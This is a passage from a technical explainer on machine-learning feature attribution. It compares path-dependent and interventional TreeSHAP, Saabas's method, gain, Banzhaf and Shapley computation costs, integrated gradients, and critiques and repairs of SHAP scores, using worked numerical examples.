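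If x₁ is at the root, its value alone leads to the low branch, where two thirds of the examples give 10 and one third give −5, an average of 5. If x₂ is at the root, the path-dependent method gives a weight of 30 per cent to the output 10 and 70 per cent to −5, an average of −0.5. The path-dependent score of x₁ is therefore 4.25 in the first tree and −1.25 in the second, while its interventional score is 1.5 in both. Liu and colleagues also prove that more data does not necessarily bring the two methods' scores together. As the sample grows, the path-dependent score for the tree with x₁ at the root converges to 4.25 rather than 1.5.

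### Do the differences cancel out in large models?

Large ensembles can cancel some of this dependence on order. A model that averages the outputs of trees A and B gets path-dependent scores of 0.3 and 0.3, because TreeSHAP averages the trees' scores too. But training tends to put the most informative features near the root in tree after tree, so it doesn't balance the orders.

Liu and colleagues tested models trained with XGBoost, a library for tree ensembles. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.3, adding background samples substantially reduced the error of scores computed by running the model on background data, but it did not reduce the error of the path-dependent scores. Even with uncorrelated features, the path-dependent scores were less accurate, because the counts deep in a tree come from few examples.

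They then trained models on 96 real datasets and split each model's predictions into the effects of single features and interactions between them. For the most important of these effects, the path-dependent method differed from a calculation on the full background data by more than 30 per cent on 33 datasets. Using only 50 background rows caused differences that large on 18 datasets, and using 100 rows did so on 9. The study did not rewrite any of these models, so it did not measure how often reordering the splits would change an explanation.

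On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the two methods supported different conclusions. In the calculation on background data, being of prime working age had a slight extra positive effect for husbands and an effect near zero or slightly negative for wives. The path-dependent calculation showed no such difference.

### Saabas's method, gain and split count

Older scores for trees depend on structure even more directly. Saabas's method follows an input's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average output of the training examples that reach that point. For the input (1, 1) in tree A, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after the x₁ split and to 1 after the x₂ split, so x₁ gets 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.2. In tree B, x₁ gets 0.2 and x₂ gets 0.4. For the input (0, 0), tree A's path ends after the x₁ split, so x₁ gets −0.4 and x₂ gets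 0, while tree B gives −0.4 to x₂ and 0 to x₁.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, explain that Saabas's method is a Shapley calculation that uses only one order of the features, the order on the path. They illustrate the resulting bias with an "and" of several independent features. With three features that are each on half the time, the average output rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 along the path where all three are on. The root feature gets 1/8 and the last one gets 1/2, although all three play the same role.

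Gain and split count score features for the whole model. Gain adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the training error. Suppose the true labels match x₁ ∧ x₂ exactly and error is measured as variance. The variance starts at 0.24, falls to 0.08 after tree A's x₁ split and reaches 0 after its x₂ split. So x₁ has a gain of 0.16 and x₂ has 0.08, and in tree B these gains are swapped. Split count is the number of splits that use a feature. Each feature has a split count of 1 in both trees A and B, but in Filom and colleagues' pair, X₂ has a count of 1 in one tree and 2 in the other.

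These methods can also credit a dummy variable. Suppose the function is just x₁, and another feature, z, is related to x₁ as x₂ was, agreeing with it in 80 per cent of the data. One tree splits only on x₁. The other splits on z first and then on x₁ in both branches. Random forests can produce trees like the second one because each split can use only a random selection of the features. The SHAP and Saabas scores in the table are for an input with both features on.

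| Score | Splits only on x₁ | Splits on z, then x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | x₁ = 0.5, z = 0 | x₁ = 0.5, z = 0 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | x₁ = 0.5, z = 0 | x₁ = 0.35, z = 0.15 |
| Saabas | x₁ = 0.5, z = 0 | x₁ = 0.2, z = 0.3 |
| Gain | x₁ = 0.25, z = 0 | x₁ = 0.16, z = 0.09 |
| Split count | x₁ = 1, z = 0 | x₁ = 2, z = 1 |

In the tree that splits on z first, Saabas's method gives z more credit than the only feature that affects the output. A true conditional calculation would also give z a score of 0.15, but for both trees.

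### Consistency and the order of splits

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues criticised gain, split count and Saabas's method for a related fault they called inconsistency. A method is inconsistent if a feature's score can fall when the model changes to rely on it more. In their example, a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, with equal numbers of patients in each of the four groups. The tree splits on fever first, and for a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. Cough now matters more, but its Saabas score for the same patient falls to 25.

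Most of that change comes from reordering the splits. Moving cough to the root of the original tree, without changing any output, lowers its score from 40 to 20, and the extra 10 points then raise it to 25. SHAP gives cough a score of 30 in the original model and 35 in the new one.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the original tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above average risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP. A smaller group gave more to fever, the feature at the root, so some people's intuitions also followed the tree's structure.

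Path-dependent TreeSHAP can have the same fault when features are correlated. In tree A, the path-dependent score of x₁ is 0.45. If we add 0.1 to the output whenever x₁ is on and build the new tree with x₂ at the root, that score falls to 0.185, although x₁ now matters more. Its interventional score rises from 0.3 to 0.35. This doesn't contradict the theorem that Shapley values are consistent, because that theorem compares values of v(S), and reordering the tree changes the path-dependent v(S).

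### What current software does and what to check

According to its documentation, the tree explainer in SHAP, the most widely used package, defaults to the interventional version if the user provides background data and to the path-dependent version otherwise. So leaving out one optional argument changes the method. The default has also changed since 2019, when Lundberg and colleagues described it as the path-dependent calculation, so old results may not match new ones even for the same model.

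Other packages make different choices. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python library, is path-dependent by default. The SHAP values built into XGBoost and LightGBM are also path-dependent, according to Liu and colleagues. ELI5 explains single predictions with a method like Saabas's, and its default importance score for XGBoost models is average gain. XGBoost also reports split count, under the name "Frequency".

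Somebody who wants to know how a model's output depends on its features, regardless of how the trees are arranged, should check four things:

- **Which version ran.** The SHAP package stores this in the explainer's "feature_perturbation" setting. If it is path-dependent, the user can supply background data and compare the two sets of scores.
- **Whether the "approximate" option is on.** In SHAP this option runs Saabas's method, and the documentation warns that it gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.
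- **Whether there is enough background data.** Liu and colleagues suggest computing the results with 100 rows and again with 200, and seeing whether they closely match. SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows, but Liu and colleagues report that the package uses at most 100, so it is worth checking how many rows the explainer kept.
- **How strongly the features are correlated.** Correlated features are where the order of the splits can change path-dependent scores even with unlimited data.

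## What does it cost to compute a value that ignores the formula?

Rewriting a formula cannot change a function-based value, but it can greatly change how long the value takes to compute. The Shapley formula compares outputs for every set of variables. With 20 variables there are 2²⁰ sets, about a million, and with 60 there are about 10¹⁸. For a large model, an exact calculation is practical only if the model's written form allows a shortcut.

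### Why the general problem is hard

Computing the influence of x means counting the settings at which flipping x changes the output. Harder and colleagues cite proofs that computing influence or the Shapley value is #P-complete ("sharp P complete"). Both amount to counting solutions, and a fast algorithm for either would give a fast algorithm for every other counting problem of this kind. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

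Computing influence is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. If we add a new variable z to any formula g to make g ∧ z, flipping z changes the output exactly when g is true, so the influence of z is the share of settings of g's variables that make g true. Even checking whether z is a dummy variable requires finding out whether g can ever be true, which is the problem SAT solvers work on. The weight-difference heuristic skips this check, which makes it fast but also means it can give credit to a dummy.

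SHAP values are hard to compute for a similar reason. They add up to the prediction minus the model's average output. If every setting is equally likely in the background distribution, the average output of a yes-or-no model is the share of settings at which it outputs 1. When the two-variable alarm is sounding, for example, its output is 1 and its average output is 1/4, so the scores add up to 3/4. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the share of settings that sound the alarm, which is one in four. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that under a mild condition, computing SHAP values for any class of Boolean models is at least as hard as counting solutions for that class.

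Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues list logistic regression and perceptrons among the hard models, even though they look simple, in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*. A perceptron, like the shareholders' vote, outputs 1 when a weighted sum passes a threshold.

SHAP values are also hard to compute for cubes joined by "or". It is easy to find a setting that makes such a formula true, because making any one cube true is enough, but counting all such settings is hard because the cubes can overlap. A fast randomized algorithm can still approximate the count, but Arenas and colleagues prove that, under widely believed assumptions, no such algorithm exists for SHAP values, even if every cube has at most two variables and none is negated. Under similar assumptions, no fast algorithm can reliably tell which of two variables has the higher SHAP value.

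The cube formulas of Nadel and Wettenstein give the Shapley and Banzhaf values of a weighted sum of cubes in time proportional to the length of the sum. Each cube can be scored separately because the sum counts every true cube. An "or" of cubes looks almost the same, but it counts cubes that are true together only once, so the calculation has to keep track of every overlap.

### Forms that make it easy

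If no two parts of an "or" are ever true together, there is no overlap, so the shares of settings that make each part true can be added. If the parts of an "and" have no variables in common, their shares can be multiplied. Computer scientists call the first property determinism and the second decomposability. Arenas and colleagues prove that SHAP values take only polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) for circuits with both properties, if the features are independent in the background distribution. Dropping either requirement on the circuit makes the problem #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as the #P-complete problems.

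Decision trees can be written as circuits of this kind, because each input follows exactly one path. So can binary decision diagrams that test each variable at most once on any path. These are like trees, except that branches can merge when the rest of the calculation is the same.

For example, one decision tree for (x ∧ y ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z) tests y first and outputs 0 if y is off. If y is on, it tests z and outputs 1 if z is off. If z is on, it tests x and outputs 1 if x is on and 0 otherwise.

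We first work up from the bottom, finding the share of settings that give 1 below each split. This share is 1/2 at the x split. At the z split it is the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4. We then work down from the top, finding the share of settings that reach each split. A variable's Banzhaf value is the share that reaches its split, multiplied by the difference between the "on" and "off" branches:

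| Split | Share of settings that reach it | Share giving 1 if on | Share giving 1 if off | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| z | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/4 |
| x | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Without the minus sign, these are also the influences, because each variable in this function can only push the output in one direction.

Another tree for the same function tests x first, then y on both branches, and then z if x is off and y is on. It has four splits instead of three, so the calculation is slightly longer. The two y splits contribute 1/2 and 1/4, which again add up to 3/4. The other values also stay the same.

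The difference in work can be much greater for larger functions. Suppose the output is 1 when both members of at least one of 20 pairs are on: (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (x₂₀ ∧ y₂₀). A decision diagram that tests the pairs one after another needs 40 splits. A diagram that tests all the x variables first needs over a million, because the y variables that matter depend on which x variables are on, so it has to distinguish 2²⁰ cases before it tests any y.

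### Timings on circuits, trees and databases

Harder and colleagues timed these calculations on formulas from benchmark circuits, with a limit of one hour. They computed influence with a model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions without listing them all. They also converted the formulas to decision diagrams and used these to compute blame, which depends on how many other variables must flip before a variable becomes decisive. Each score is for one variable, and the blame times exclude the time spent building the diagram.

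| Variables in the formula | Influence by model counting | Building the decision diagram | Blame from the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 ms | 1 ms | 3.6 seconds |
| 44 | 7 ms | 3 ms | 12 minutes |
| 45 | 7 ms | 4 ms | 51 minutes |
| 156 | 11 ms | 54 seconds | over an hour |
| 352 | 34 ms | over an hour | no diagram |
| 1,072 | 230 ms | over an hour | no diagram |

#P-completeness concerns the worst case, and these circuits are evidently much easier than that. If all 1,072 variables took as long as the one tested, their influences would take about four minutes. Blame is harder because it requires a search at every setting for the smallest group of variables to flip. Computing it by model counting took over an hour even for the smallest circuit.

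The influence times are for formulas that consist of clauses joined by "and". Programs usually convert other formulas to this form by adding helper variables, which preserves the number of solutions but can change the influences. For example, x ∨ y with a helper h becomes a formula that is true when h is on and x ∨ y is true. The influence of x falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because flipping x now changes the output only when y is off and h is on. Harder and colleagues avoid this by writing a formula that is true exactly when flipping x changes the output, then converting it and counting its solutions. This took 8.6 seconds on the largest circuit.

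Function-based explanations of tree models now take far less time to compute. Nadel and Wettenstein used their algorithm, WOODELF, to explain 3 million predictions against about 5 million background rows, for a model with 100 trees, each up to six splits deep. This took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and they estimate that the SHAP package would have taken eight years.

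The SHAP package is so slow because it compares every prediction with every background row, which makes about 15 trillion pairs. WOODELF instead uses the fact that, for a given leaf, the only thing that matters about a background row is which splits on the path to that leaf it would follow. Six splits allow at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so the algorithm counts the rows with each pattern and does the calculation once per pattern. It turns each combination of a prediction's pattern and a background pattern into a cube:

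- If only the explained case would follow the path at a split, the feature must be present, so the cube gets that variable.
- If only the background row would follow it, the feature must be absent, so the cube gets the variable's negation.
- If both would follow it, the cube stays the same.
- If neither would, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, so the algorithm drops the cube.

The first three cases leave up to 3⁶ = 729 combinations for a path with six splits. A path with 20 splits could have about 3.5 billion, so older methods may be faster for very deep trees.

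These timings also weaken one reason for using path-dependent SHAP, the structure-based version, which is that it is faster to compute. On the same data, the SHAP package took 51 minutes for path-dependent values, compared with the estimated eight years for function-based ones. WOODELF took 96 seconds for the path-dependent values and 162 seconds for the function-based ones.

Databases raise a similar problem. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) scores how much each row of a database contributed to the answer to a query. In one example, the query is whether Quentin Tarantino received a best-director nomination for a film with any of the listed actors, and the task is to find which actor contributed most to the answer "yes". The method represents the answer as a formula with one variable for each row being scored. It then breaks the formula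 into parts with no variables in common, splitting on a variable where necessary. One pass up the resulting tree and one pass down give every row's Banzhaf value, whereas earlier methods repeated the calculation for each row. On formulas with more than 1,600 variables, this change alone made the calculation over 100 times faster on average.

The method also simplifies the formula before and during this process. For example, it can rewrite (x₁ ∧ y ∧ z) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y ∧ z) as (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (y ∧ z), where each variable appears only once. Simplifying doesn't change the Banzhaf value, because the value depends only on the function the formula computes.

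Abramovich and colleagues tested the method on nearly a million formulas, with a limit of one hour per formula. It finished 99.98 per cent of those from a film database, with a median time of about a millisecond, and 93 per cent of those from a business benchmark, where formulas have up to 139,095 variables. Shapley values take longer because the calculation must also count how many variables are on.

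### Neural networks

Exact Shapley values are rarely easy to compute for a trained neural network. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies binarized networks, whose weights and signals take only two values. Computing SHAP values for these networks is efficient if their width and sparsity are fixed, but it can be hard even if the number of layers is fixed.

Most users therefore choose a method that needs less computation. The table compares how much each method needs to explain one 14-by-14-pixel image, which has 196 features. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes gradients or sends scores back to the inputs.

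| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| LRP, gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Leave-one-out | 197 forward |
| Exact Shapley values with one baseline | 2¹⁹⁶ forward, about 10⁵⁹ |

Leave-one-out needs one pass for each feature plus one for the original input, so a 224-by-224-pixel image would need 50,177 passes and a loan application with five features would need six. Speed is a reason to prefer LRP to these two methods, but not to gradient × input, which is function-based and just as fast. The choice between LRP and gradient × input depends on how accurate LRP's scores are.

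Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute exact Shapley values for some networks without testing every set of features. Their algorithm groups many sets together and finds upper and lower bounds on the network's output for the group. If the bounds are equal, it doesn't need to test the sets individually. Otherwise, it splits the group by whether the sets contain another feature and repeats the process on each part.

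On one dataset with 2²⁵ sets, the algorithm took about five minutes, while a program that tests every set ran out of memory on datasets with more than 2²⁰ sets. On another dataset with 2⁶⁰ sets, the algorithm took 13 seconds to find each score to within 10 per cent of the network's output, but it could not find exact values in the ten minutes allowed. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight bounds.

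The time this approach takes can depend on how the function is written. The simplest way to find bounds is interval arithmetic, which combines the possible range of each part of a calculation. For the alarm, form A is x(1 − y). Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the product does too. Form B is x − xy. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference, although the true output is never negative. If we split on y first, form A gives exactly 0 when y = 1, because one factor is 0, so only the y = 0 group needs another split. Form B needs another split in both groups, though the resulting Shapley values are the same.

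### Sampling and rounding errors

When exact Shapley values would take too long to compute, programs usually estimate them from a random sample of feature sets or orders. Two equivalent models can then get different estimates even though their exact values are equal. In the alarm example, x contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its exact value is 1/2. An estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.05, so one run could easily give 0.46 for form A and another 0.55 for form B. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many orders.

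This difference comes from the samples, not the formulas. If the program uses the same random orders and the same background rows for both forms, it gets the same outputs and so the same estimate, apart from rounding. A test of whether an estimator is function-based should therefore use a fixed random seed.

More samples do not help if the estimator depends on the network's structure. DeepSHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values by applying DeepLIFT's rules to each background row and averaging the results, so it can still give different scores for equivalent networks such as F and G.

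A single run of a sampling method doesn't show how large its error is, so Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, a popular sampling method, 100 times on the same network to measure how much its estimates varied. With the largest samples that fitted in memory, the 100 runs took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset, while their algorithm computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

Mathematically exact algorithms can still give different results because computers round numbers. Li and colleagues compared their fast algorithm for Shapley values on decision trees with another fast one, Linear TreeShap, and found that Linear TreeShap's numerical error was up to 10¹⁵ times larger. They trace this to a step that greatly magnifies small rounding errors.

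## What does invariance to rewriting leave undecided?

Invariance to rewriting does not determine which invariant method to use, what baseline or background data to give it, or whether its scores measure what the user wants to know.

Two invariant methods can give different attributions even for a very simple function. Suppose a glue needs equal parts resin and hardener, so that x₁ litres of resin and x₂ litres of hardener make min(x₁, x₂) portions, where "min" means the smaller number. With 1 litre of resin and 3 of hardener, the output is 1. At the baseline, (0, 0), the output is 0.

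On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), there is less resin than hardener, so the output depends only on the resin and integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value comes from adding the ingredients one at a time. In either order, the first makes no glue and the second makes one portion, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

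The two methods also react differently to small changes. If the hardener falls from 3 litres to 1.01, neither method's scores change. If it then falls to 0.99, integrated gradients moves all the credit from the resin to the hardener, while each Shapley value drops only from 0.5 to 0.495.

### Baselines, background data and encodings

The choice of baseline can also change the scores, even when the model and the method stay the same. Both integrated gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value give a score of 0 to any input that equals its baseline value. With an all-black baseline, the black patches in a photograph of a panda get a score of 0, even if the network needs them to recognise the panda. *Causal Integrated Gradients* describes a variant called expected gradients, which averages over many baselines to avoid relying on a single one, but the scores still depend on which collection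 of baselines the user chose.

The choice of background distribution can change both the order and the signs of the scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, analyze a model that adds up weighted features. Their formula implies that each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its actual value and its background average.

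Suppose a bank scores applicants by 0.5 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debts, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 0.5.

| Background | Average income | Average debts | Score of income | Score of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | 15 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Applicants under 30 | 35 | 10 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

This person's main problem is a low income when compared with all applicants, but compared with other young applicants, the income is a slight advantage and the debts are the problem. Both explanations are correct, but the applicant needs to know which comparison the bank made.

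Attributions can also depend on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base. If its inputs are the area of the base and the height, it computes area × height, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input half the credit. If its inputs are the side of the base and the height, it computes side² × height, and the side gets two thirds of the credit. The Shapley value gives each input half in both versions, because it uses only the volumes with each input at zero or at its actual value.

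Shapley values depend on how the inputs are grouped. In x ∧ y ∧ z, with all three variables on and a baseline of all three off, each variable gets 1/3. If an analyst treats y and z as one feature, x and the pair each get 1/2. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for grouped features, divides the credit first between groups and then within each group, which gives 1/2 to x and 1/4 each to y and z. The SHAP package's partition explainer computes Owen values, so its scores depend on the grouping.

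### Shifting the inputs by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change of encoding on networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on images whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0, and changed the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for each picture, with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

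Shifting the inputs can change gradient × input even when the output stays the same. Suppose a picture has two pixels, (1, 0.5), and the first network computes 2x + y, so the output is 2.5. Subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the picture into (0, −0.5), and the second network computes 2x + y + 3, which is again 2.5. The gradients are 2 and 1 in both networks, but gradient × input gives 2 and 0.5 for the first and 0 and −0.5 for the second.

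Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) changes in the same way, because (0, 0) is a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second. With a black picture as the baseline, the scores are 2 and 0.5 in both encodings.

Kindermans and colleagues call the requirement that such shifts leave the scores unchanged "input invariance". It differs from implementation invariance, which compares two networks that give the same output for the same numbers. The two networks here are different functions, because for the numbers (0, −0.5) the first outputs −0.5 and the second outputs 2.5. A method can meet either requirement without meeting the other:

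| Method | Same scores after the shift? | Same scores for equivalent networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No |
| Gradient × input | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes | Yes |

In a second experiment, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, and again adjusted the biases. Integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkered pattern appeared in the explanations of the digits. PatternAttribution, a method that takes its reference point from how the data vary, passed both tests.

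Integrated gradients fails when the user shifts the data but not the baseline. If the user adds the same pattern to both, the differences between input and baseline stay the same, as do the gradients along the line between them, so the scores can't change. Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalizing the data, which undoes a constant shift, but they warn that it doesn't protect against every transformation.

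### Equal on the data but different elsewhere

Models that agree on all realistic inputs, but not on every possible one, can still get different scores from an invariant method.

Suppose x₁ is 1 if an applicant owns a car, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant pays for car insurance. In the data, half the applicants have both and half have neither. Four models give 1 to everyone with an insured car and 0 to everyone else in the data, but they differ in the two cases that never occur. For an applicant with an insured car, their marginal SHAP scores, which fill in absent features from the background data, are:

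| Model | Output for a car without insurance | Output for insurance without a car | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ ∧ x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 | −2 | 3/2 | −1 |

The scores add up to 1/2 in every row because the output is 1 and the average is 1/2. The split between x₁ and x₂ depends only on the model's outputs in the two impossible cases. If a model outputs p for a car without insurance and q for insurance without a car, the score is (1 + p − q)/4 for x₁ and (1 + q − p)/4 for x₂.

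Marginal SHAP creates the impossible cases by combining the applicant's car with somebody else's insurance. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is the product of the other two. When SHAP replaces only the third input, the new value almost never equals that product. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may mean little, but the explanation still uses those outputs.

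In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this weakness to build classifiers that discriminated by race or gender on real data. The explanations from SHAP and LIME, another popular method, hid the discrimination. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) got nearly identical results on one of the datasets in *SHLIME*. An auditor who finds a low SHAP score for race therefore can't conclude that the model ignores race.

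### Conditional SHAP and its price

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible cases by averaging only over cases that match the features already present. In the car example, each feature determines the other. The average output is 1/2 with no features present and 1 with either or both, so x₁ and x₂ get 1/4 each for all four models. Models that agree on all the data always get the same conditional scores.

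This invariance means that a dummy variable can receive credit. The model x₁ doesn't depend on x₂, yet x₂ gets 1/4, because knowing about the insurance reveals whether there is a car. Kumar and colleagues describe an unresolved debate about whether this is a fault. Adler and colleagues favour counting such indirect information, which can help to detect redlining, where a lender uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

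Conditional SHAP also requires knowing far more about the data. With d features there are 2ᵈ sets of present features, and each needs its own conditional distribution. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is one attempt to estimate these distributions.

A further problem is that adding a redundant feature can change the scores of the others. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a feature C that always equals another feature B. For example, take the function A ∧ B, where A and B are independent and each is on half the time, and explain the case where everything is on:

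| Method | Features listed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A, B | 3/8 | 3/8 | – |
| Marginal | A, B, C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Conditional | A, B | 3/8 | 3/8 | – |
| Conditional | A, B, C | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With C in the list, B's conditional score falls by more than half. B and C together get only 1/3, less than B had before C was added, while A gains. The earlier proof about adding a dummy variable doesn't apply because C makes a contribution. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different scores depending on whether they list C.

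Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22". Frye and colleagues propose a way out based on knowledge of causes. If B causes C, their method uses only orders in which B comes before C, so B gets all of their shared credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* takes a similar approach and openly gives up the dummy axiom. For example, if a model uses only the activity of a gene, ordinary integrated gradients gives no credit to the transcription factor, a protein that regulates the gene, while the causal version can. The paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about accounting for such dependence, and recommends it when the goal is to understand the process that produced the data. The same credit would mislead somebody who wants to know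 what the model itself responds to.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the highest score

Some critics argue that SHAP scores are wrong even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare the scores with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if their actual values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

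In one of their examples, the output is 1 when x₄ is on and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on. When all four are on, the output is 0. The values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ guarantee this, since three is not two, and no other minimal set does. So x₄ is irrelevant. But with all 16 inputs equally likely, its SHAP score is the largest:

| Feature | Relevant? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Yes | −0.12 each |
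| x₄ | No | 0.17 |

The score of x₄ is positive because the output can be 1 only when x₄ is on. Learning that x₄ is on therefore raises the average output, or leaves it at 0 if the other three are already known to be on.

Huang and Marques-Silva object that a reader would take the score to mean that x₄ matters most to this prediction, even though holding x₄ fixed is never necessary to keep the output at 0 and changing it never helps to change the output. A defender of SHAP can reply that x₄ is not a dummy variable. Flipping it changes the output for 6 of the 16 inputs, as many as for any other feature. SHAP measures how each feature moves the average output, while relevance concerns what is enough to guarantee this output. Someone who wants to know what to change to get a different decision needs to know which features are relevant.

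Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions like this exist for any number of features from four upwards, but not that they are common. They also prove that a milder fault, giving an irrelevant feature a score other than 0, affects at least about 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹ functions of n variables, which is only about the square root of the total number of such functions. With four variables, that is about 250 out of 65,536. They call their bounds loose, so the true number may be much higher, but even the true number wouldn't measure how often trained models have the fault. They note that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did not accept the paper in 2023, and they recommend reading the public reviews.

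Kumar and colleagues raise a more general doubt about whether the Shapley value is the only reasonable choice. Shapley's uniqueness proof depends on additivity, his condition about sums of games. They argue that adding two games has no clear meaning in an explanation, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent" as the others.

### Repairs to the SHAP score

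Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the choice of v, the value given to each set of features, and not the Shapley value itself. Their example has two features, each on half the time:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, and x₂ is irrelevant. But the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. Fixing x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, so the two effects cancel. Fixing x₂ first raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4, and fixing it second changes nothing.

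Their main repair sets v to 1 if the features in a set guarantee the output, and to 0 otherwise. Shapley values calculated from this v are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the four-feature example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ get 1/3 each and x₄ gets 0. Under this repair, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the scores are still function-based.

The repaired scores don't reflect the size of each variable's effect. In 2a + 1.5b with both variables equal to 1, guaranteeing the exact output of 3.5 requires fixing both a and b, so each gets 1/2, although a adds more than b. A user can choose to ignore small changes in the output, but then the scores depend on the cut-off. If changes of up to 1.6 don't count, fixing a alone keeps the output close enough to 3.5 but fixing b alone does not, so a gets 1 and b gets 0.

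The repaired scores can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard (at least as hard as the problem SAT solvers work on) even for deterministic and decomposable circuits, whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

They also tried a repair that needs less computation. It replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the prediction being explained and 0 when it doesn't, then runs SHAP as usual. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. These trees came from earlier work on SHAP's faults, so 43 out of 112 is not an estimate of how often the fault occurs in practice. This repair also doesn't change the ranking in the four-feature example, because that model's output is already 0 or 1, so the replacement only swaps the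 two values and reverses the sign of every score.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, found the all-or-nothing repair too coarse because two sets of features may both fail to guarantee a prediction even though one comes much closer. They therefore score features by how many adversarial examples the features rule out. An adversarial example here is an input that gives a different prediction after changes to a minimal set of features.

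In one example, a prediction depends on three features, and fixing any two of them guarantees it, so the 2024 repair gives each feature 1/3. Changing features 1 and 2 gives one adversarial example, changing 1 and 3 gives four, and changing 2 and 3 gives two. Keeping either feature of a pair fixed rules out that pair's examples, so the two features share the credit equally. The Shapley version of the new scores therefore has the ratio 5 : 3 : 6, with feature 3 ranked first. For decision trees, the new scores take polynomial time to compute.

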